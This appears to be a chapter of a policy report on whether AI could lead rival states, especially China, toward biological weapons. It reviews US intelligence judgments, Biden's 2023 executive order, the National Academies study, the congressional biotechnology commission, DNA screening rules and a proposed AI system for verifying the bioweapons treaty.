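The ATA supports several parts of this chain. The U.S. Intelligence Community describes Beijing as "deeply suspicious of Washington's intentions" and convinced that the United States is trying to contain China's rise. It also judges that adversaries keep CBW programs partly because they believe the United States has such weapons, which is close to Paxton's final step. The agencies use the term "security dilemma" for satellites, writing that making American satellites safer and more capable will create one for competitors and "probably will incentivize them to pursue new weapons".

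The fifth step has no such support. The U.S. Intelligence Community writes that other powers are responding to the American lead in AI by building competitive AI industries of their own. Fear of American technology can also push China toward diplomacy. Chinese officials probably worry that Golden Dome, the planned missile defense of the US homeland, would make Washington quicker to start military action in a crisis. The agencies think this worry is likely leading China to focus on international arms control talks, even as it continues to improve its missiles.

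The judgment that some adversaries already believe the United States has biological weapons also weakens Paxton's argument in one respect. If China is one of them, the AI race can do less to change its mind. AI would matter most if Beijing were still undecided, or if it came to think an American program had suddenly become much more dangerous. The agencies do not say which adversaries hold the belief or how firmly.

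A more serious objection is that a biological weapon would be a poor response to the fear Paxton describes. It would not close the gap in AI or protect Chinese citizens from an American pathogen. Protecting them would require vaccines, treatments and early detection. If Beijing wanted to deter an attack by threatening retaliation, it has a growing nuclear arsenal, and the U.S. Intelligence Community reports that Beijing views nuclear modernization as critical to competition with the United States. Paxton's own doubts about the usefulness of biological weapons strengthen this objection.

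He could reply that governments do not always choose the most suitable response. The Soviet Union had a huge nuclear arsenal and ran a large biological program anyway. A purely defensive reaction could also worsen the dilemma. If China responded by expanding research on dangerous pathogens in military laboratories, for example, American analysts would see more secrecy and more dual-use work, the kinds of evidence behind the State Department's existing concerns about China.

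Chinese analysts have the same trouble interpreting US biodefense work. Alison Tamasi, one of the officials behind the Army's biodefense strategy, told Vincent that the strategy has no offensive purpose. The Army plans to use AI to combine medical, environmental and intelligence data to spot outbreaks early, which is ordinary defensive work. But a suspicious analyst in Beijing would still see an army combining AI and biology, and could not send an inspector to check her claim.

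Paxton's argument is therefore more convincing about how mistrust could grow than about China deciding to build a weapon. It would be much stronger with evidence that Chinese leaders connect the American lead in AI with American biological weapons. American agencies may struggle to get that evidence. The U.S. Intelligence Community acknowledges that dual-use technologies make new WMD capabilities harder to detect and track, and a change in leaders' beliefs produces even fewer detectable signs than a laboratory does.

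## What did the 2023 executive order and the biotechnology commission say about AI and state programs?

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) dealt mainly with people who could not make a biological weapon without help. Congress's National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology worried mainly about China, which already has many biologists. Its report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), predicts that China will "weaponize biotechnology". But the evidence given alongside that prediction concerns surveillance, gene editing and enhanced soldiers, and the commission traces China's ambitions to a state strategy that predates today's AI tools. Both documents treat AI as adding to what a weapon-maker can do.

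### Biden's order and the people it had in view

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. On biological risks, he gave federal agencies four main jobs:

- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and to recommend ways of overseeing the models concerned.
- The Defense Department had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the government. It was to cover how AI can raise or lower biological risks, and whether training AI on the government's own pathogen data is dangerous.
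- The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, so that suppliers would check both the sequence and the customer. Agencies that fund life sciences would then make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed it.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to make companies report on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests and the steps they took to prevent theft.

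Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than general chatbots, so nearly all of them would have fallen below the higher threshold. The rule could bind only companies within reach of US law, so the government would not have learned through it about a model that a foreign defense ministry trained in secret.

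The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" shows that Biden's staff had non-experts in mind. It covered large, general models that could pose a serious risk to security, and its first example was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use CBRN weapons. Under the reporting rules, companies were likewise asked for tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for "non-state actors" to get. A model that doubled the speed of a military institute's experts but was useless to beginners would have fit neither phrase, though the definition might still have covered it because it listed only examples.

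Parts of the executive order could apply to foreign governments. Companies had to describe how they protected their models against "sophisticated threats", which would include foreign spies. The order also called for a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on rented computers, but it justified that rule by the danger of cyberattacks. The Homeland Security evaluation was not limited to particular kinds of people or groups who might misuse AI, so it could cover states.

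The screening rules would have done little about a state program, because a government that can make DNA in its own laboratories doesn't need to buy it from a commercial supplier.

### Homeland Security's answer

Homeland Security delivered its report to the White House in April 2024 and published it in June. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes the department as writing that AI could change "the means, accessibility, or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack". A change in motive could in principle change the likelihood, but the explanation Nextgov reports is about access. Public AI tools could give "malicious actors" information they lack. "Cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, might let them do physical work anonymously, though a government with its own scientists and laboratories doesn't need either kind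 of help.

The department did mention states in one recommendation, which urged developers to protect their model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, from state as well as non-state actors, according to Grace Dille of the trade publication MeriTalk. The advice implies that some governments would like to steal advanced models, but it doesn't show that they would want them for biological weapons.

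The department also found that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, invented answers or relied on doubtful data, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). Those models date from early 2024, and general-purpose AI has improved greatly since, so the finding is a poor guide to what a state could get from AI now.

### The National Academies on what AI could design

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is the more technical of the two studies. Its committee asked what AI tools trained on biological data add to a scientist's ability to do three harmful things:

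- **Design toxins and other simple molecules.** Tools could already do this, but the harm would probably stay local.
- **Make an existing pathogen more dangerous.** Tools might predict a few relevant traits, but a lack of data and the complexity of living systems limited them.
- **Design a new virus from nothing.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

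In all three cases, someone would still have to make and test the result, and the committee considered this a major bottleneck that better design software does not remove.

The committee considered possible attackers ranging from individuals to state-sponsored weapons programs, but it reached no conclusion about any government. The National Academies described the study as a review of the science, not a threat assessment, and the committee saw no classified information. The committee wrote that in judging risk "intent cannot be separated from capability", but it studied only capability. For the other parts of a risk assessment, it referred readers to a 2018 framework that covers how usable a technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how well others could limit the harm.

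Two of the committee's findings still matter for states. The bottleneck in making and testing hinders an amateur far more than a government, which can pay for laboratories and staff. If AI mostly speeds up design, a state is therefore better placed than a terrorist to benefit, though it also needed the help less. The committee thought AI could already do one harmful task, redesigning toxins. That would cause harm on the local scale that US intelligence agencies associate with most state programs, though the committee didn't make that connection. It also wrote that the basic problems of producing and delivering biological weapons "have not changed in recent years", so an army that has rejected the weapons because of those problems would still have the same reasons to reject them.

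In 2025, researchers at Stanford used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, so the statement that no tool can design a new virus is no longer true. These viruses don't infect people, however, and the committee's more careful conclusion was about agents with epidemic or pandemic potential. Testing may also be becoming less of a bottleneck. The committee named better automated laboratories as a development to watch, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes AI being used in laboratories that run experiments with almost no human participation. The report still cautions that a design has to be made and tested before anyone knows whether it works.

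The committee also left general chatbots out of its study. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covers them in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Like most of the work that followed Biden's order, the paper focuses on novices. It cites assessments that such models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

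### What ended in January 2025 and what continued

President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). This ended the instruction to make companies report on their models, including the lower threshold for biological models, and removed the definition built around non-experts. The National Academies study still went ahead because the Defense Department had already commissioned it. The academies announced it in March 2025 in the release *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025).

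DNA screening also outlasted the order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the screening policy that the Trump White House issued on November 5, 2026, and calls for Congress to extend it to buyers without federal money. Everyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check customers and sequences. The administration had called for such a rule in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, along with data-sharing between suppliers about suspicious customers and government testing of advanced models. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum to support from both parties, industry and people worried about national security. She expects that foreign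 suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American buyers. That could make it harder for a poor state to buy synthetic DNA abroad without being noticed, but it would do little to hinder Russia or China.

Much like Biden's order, the biosecurity part of the Action Plan described the danger as AI giving malicious actors new ways to make pathogens. It did not present AI as a reason for a government to start a biological weapons program. In 2026, Trump returned to oversight of AI models with Executive Order 14409, which includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's order. According to the Congressional Research Service, it expands voluntary national security reviews of the most advanced models without requiring developers to get a license.

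A White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk biological research refers more clearly to rival governments. It covers purely computational work, including the development of software that could help design new organisms, only if the work involves an "entity of concern", such as a country the government distrusts. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the rule but doesn't give the reasoning behind it. Presumably, officials don't want American researchers to add to a rival's abilities, and they could have that concern whether or not they thought the rival was planning a weapon.

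### The commission's case against China

Congress created the biotechnology commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022. Congress asked it to review how emerging biotechnology affects national security and give practical advice on preserving American dominance. Four of its eleven members were serving lawmakers, two from each party. The others came from industry, universities and government, and included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, chaired the commission.

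The commission worked from April 2023 to February 2025. It consulted more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries, reviewed classified and unclassified material, and approved the report unanimously. A classified annex gives more detail on how policymakers should set priorities, but readers without access to it can't tell whether it contains evidence about weapons.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's main finding is that China "is quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" after twenty years of treating the field as a strategic priority, and that the United States has about three years to respond. It wants the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years and to both "make America innovate faster, and slow China down."

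Most of the commission's supporting evidence is commercial or scientific. In 2010 American researchers wrote 45 percent of the world's most cited papers on synthetic biology and Chinese researchers wrote 13 percent. By 2023 the American share had fallen to 7 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 60 percent. In an industry survey, 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on contractors based in China for some of their manufacturing. On AI, the commission cites BioMap, a company founded by the chief executive of the Chinese technology firm Baidu, which announced a biological model with more than 100 billion parameters. These figures are good evidence that China has become much more capable in biology, but they have no bearing on whether it wants a biological weapon, because a country that wanted only to sell medicines would have the same figures.

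### What the commission means by "weaponize"

The commission discusses weapons in several places:

- AI, engineering and automation are turning biology into a "field of design", which will create wealth but "in the wrong hands, could be used to develop powerful weapons."
- Today's "theoretical" biological weapons capabilities, of states and others alike, could be "orders of magnitude more powerful" than those of the past. The reader should imagine an adversary engineering new pathogens that no one can trace.
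- Biotechnology "supercharged by AI" could give adversaries the tools for "quiet and unstoppable chaos". The examples are microbes that eat away at bridges and a plant disease altered to attack American crops.
- China is investing in gene editing, bionic robots, biomanufacturing and the teaming of humans with machines, and has military uses for them in view. It wants a "world-class military" by 2049.
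- Adversaries could field "super soldiers" with genetic enhancements and computers linked to their brains.
- The United States has no offensive biological weapons program and will not have one, but "Other countries do."

Most of the sentences about AI and weapons use "could", "imagine" or "theoretical". They describe what might become possible and don't estimate how likely it is. The commission is much more definite about China's intent, writing that it "has every reason to believe that the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] will weaponize biotechnology."

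The commission evidently uses "weaponize" in that sentence to mean any hostile use of biotechnology, although the sentence sounds like a prediction of germ warfare when read alone. The commission supports it with China's use of genetic data to track and control Uyghurs, the creation of gene-edited babies in 2018 by a Chinese scientist it calls "ostensibly rogue", and the Chinese army's plans for troops enhanced by biotechnology. None of these is a biological weapon as the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) defines one. Elsewhere the commission warns that adversaries could "weaponize" American dependence on imported medicines by cutting off the supply.

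In its passages on weapons, the commission describes AI as making adversaries more able to cause harm. To explain why China wants military biotechnology, it cites the goal of economic and military supremacy and "Military-Civil Fusion", the party's decades-old strategy of making civilian science available to the military. Chinese leaders were naming biotechnology a priority by 2007, long before AI was of much use to biologists. AI could also have strengthened this ambition by making it more rewarding. That is plausible for military biotechnology in general, where the commission expects AI to bring large gains. Extending the argument to biological weapons would require evidence that Chinese commanders see a use for them, which the examples of surveillance, gene-edited babies and enhanced troops don't provide.

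The commission asked Congress to give the intelligence agencies the resources to "prioritize understanding adversaries' development of biotechnology and its diverse applications", which suggests that the commissioners themselves thought the evidence was thin. In the same month, the State Department judged only that China was probably capable of using public AI tools for work related to biological weapons.

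### Would outpacing China make a weapon less attractive?

The commission argues that American mastery of biotechnology is the best deterrent to biological weapons, because it would help the country prevent an attack or, failing that, detect it early and respond. The commission also says that the leading country will shape how others use the technology, and that American controls on advanced computer chips have already slowed China in a similar contest.

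The part about defense is convincing, but it doesn't depend on beating China, because a vaccine works just as well for the country in second place. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard, 2026) bases deterrence on detection, attribution, response and recovery, all of which a country can improve whatever its rank.

Slowing China's progress in biotechnology is harder to justify as a way of preventing biological weapons. The commission concedes that dangerous diseases "exist without biotechnology, and remain lethal". The National Academies likewise note that an attacker could use many existing pathogens and toxins without engineering them. A state could therefore build a crude weapon even if its biotechnology lagged behind. Export controls would do more to keep a rival from building an advanced weapon, but the commission warns that biotechnology supply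 chains are global and that clumsy controls could set back American companies.

A different objection comes from critics of technological rivalry such as Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who warned that shutting China out of a powerful technology could lead it to suspect American intentions in biology. Paxton was writing about AI, not the commission, but his worry applies more strongly to the commission's proposals because they would restrict China's access to biotechnology itself while deploying that technology throughout the US military. Chinese planners would read an American promise never to build biological weapons alongside a call for "superior and overwhelming capabilities" in biology.

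The commission wants the Defense Department to define principles for the ethical use of biotechnology, arguing that the ban on biological weapons no longer covers all the ways the technology could cause harm. It also calls for work with other countries on safety standards, "including China where prudent". These steps might reassure a government that is unsure whether the United States has biological weapons, but they would probably do little to reassure one that already believes it does, as some adversaries do according to US intelligence.

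Mauroni's suspicion that officials exaggerate biological threats to get funding also applies to the commission, which was asking Congress for $15 billion. The commission's examples of bridge-eating microbes and super soldiers illustrate what the money might guard against. It does not claim that any state has built them.

### Trump's plan to check the treaty with AI

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. A 2024 Homeland Security report produced under Biden's order had already called for AI tools to trace attacks to their source and monitor compliance with weapons agreements, Axios reported at the time.

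Of these proposals, verification would most directly affect whether a government wants a biological weapon, because it would raise the risk of getting caught and ease fear of rivals. In his speech, Trump presented AI as a way to enforce the ban, not as a cause of new interest in the weapons.

He didn't explain how the system would work. Software might compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, and flag discrepancies for analysts. Judging the purpose of the work, which determines whether the convention prohibits it, would still be difficult. Governments would also have to agree on whose software to trust and what data to give it, which may be harder than writing the software. In December 2026, more than a year after the speech, the convention still had no way to verify compliance.
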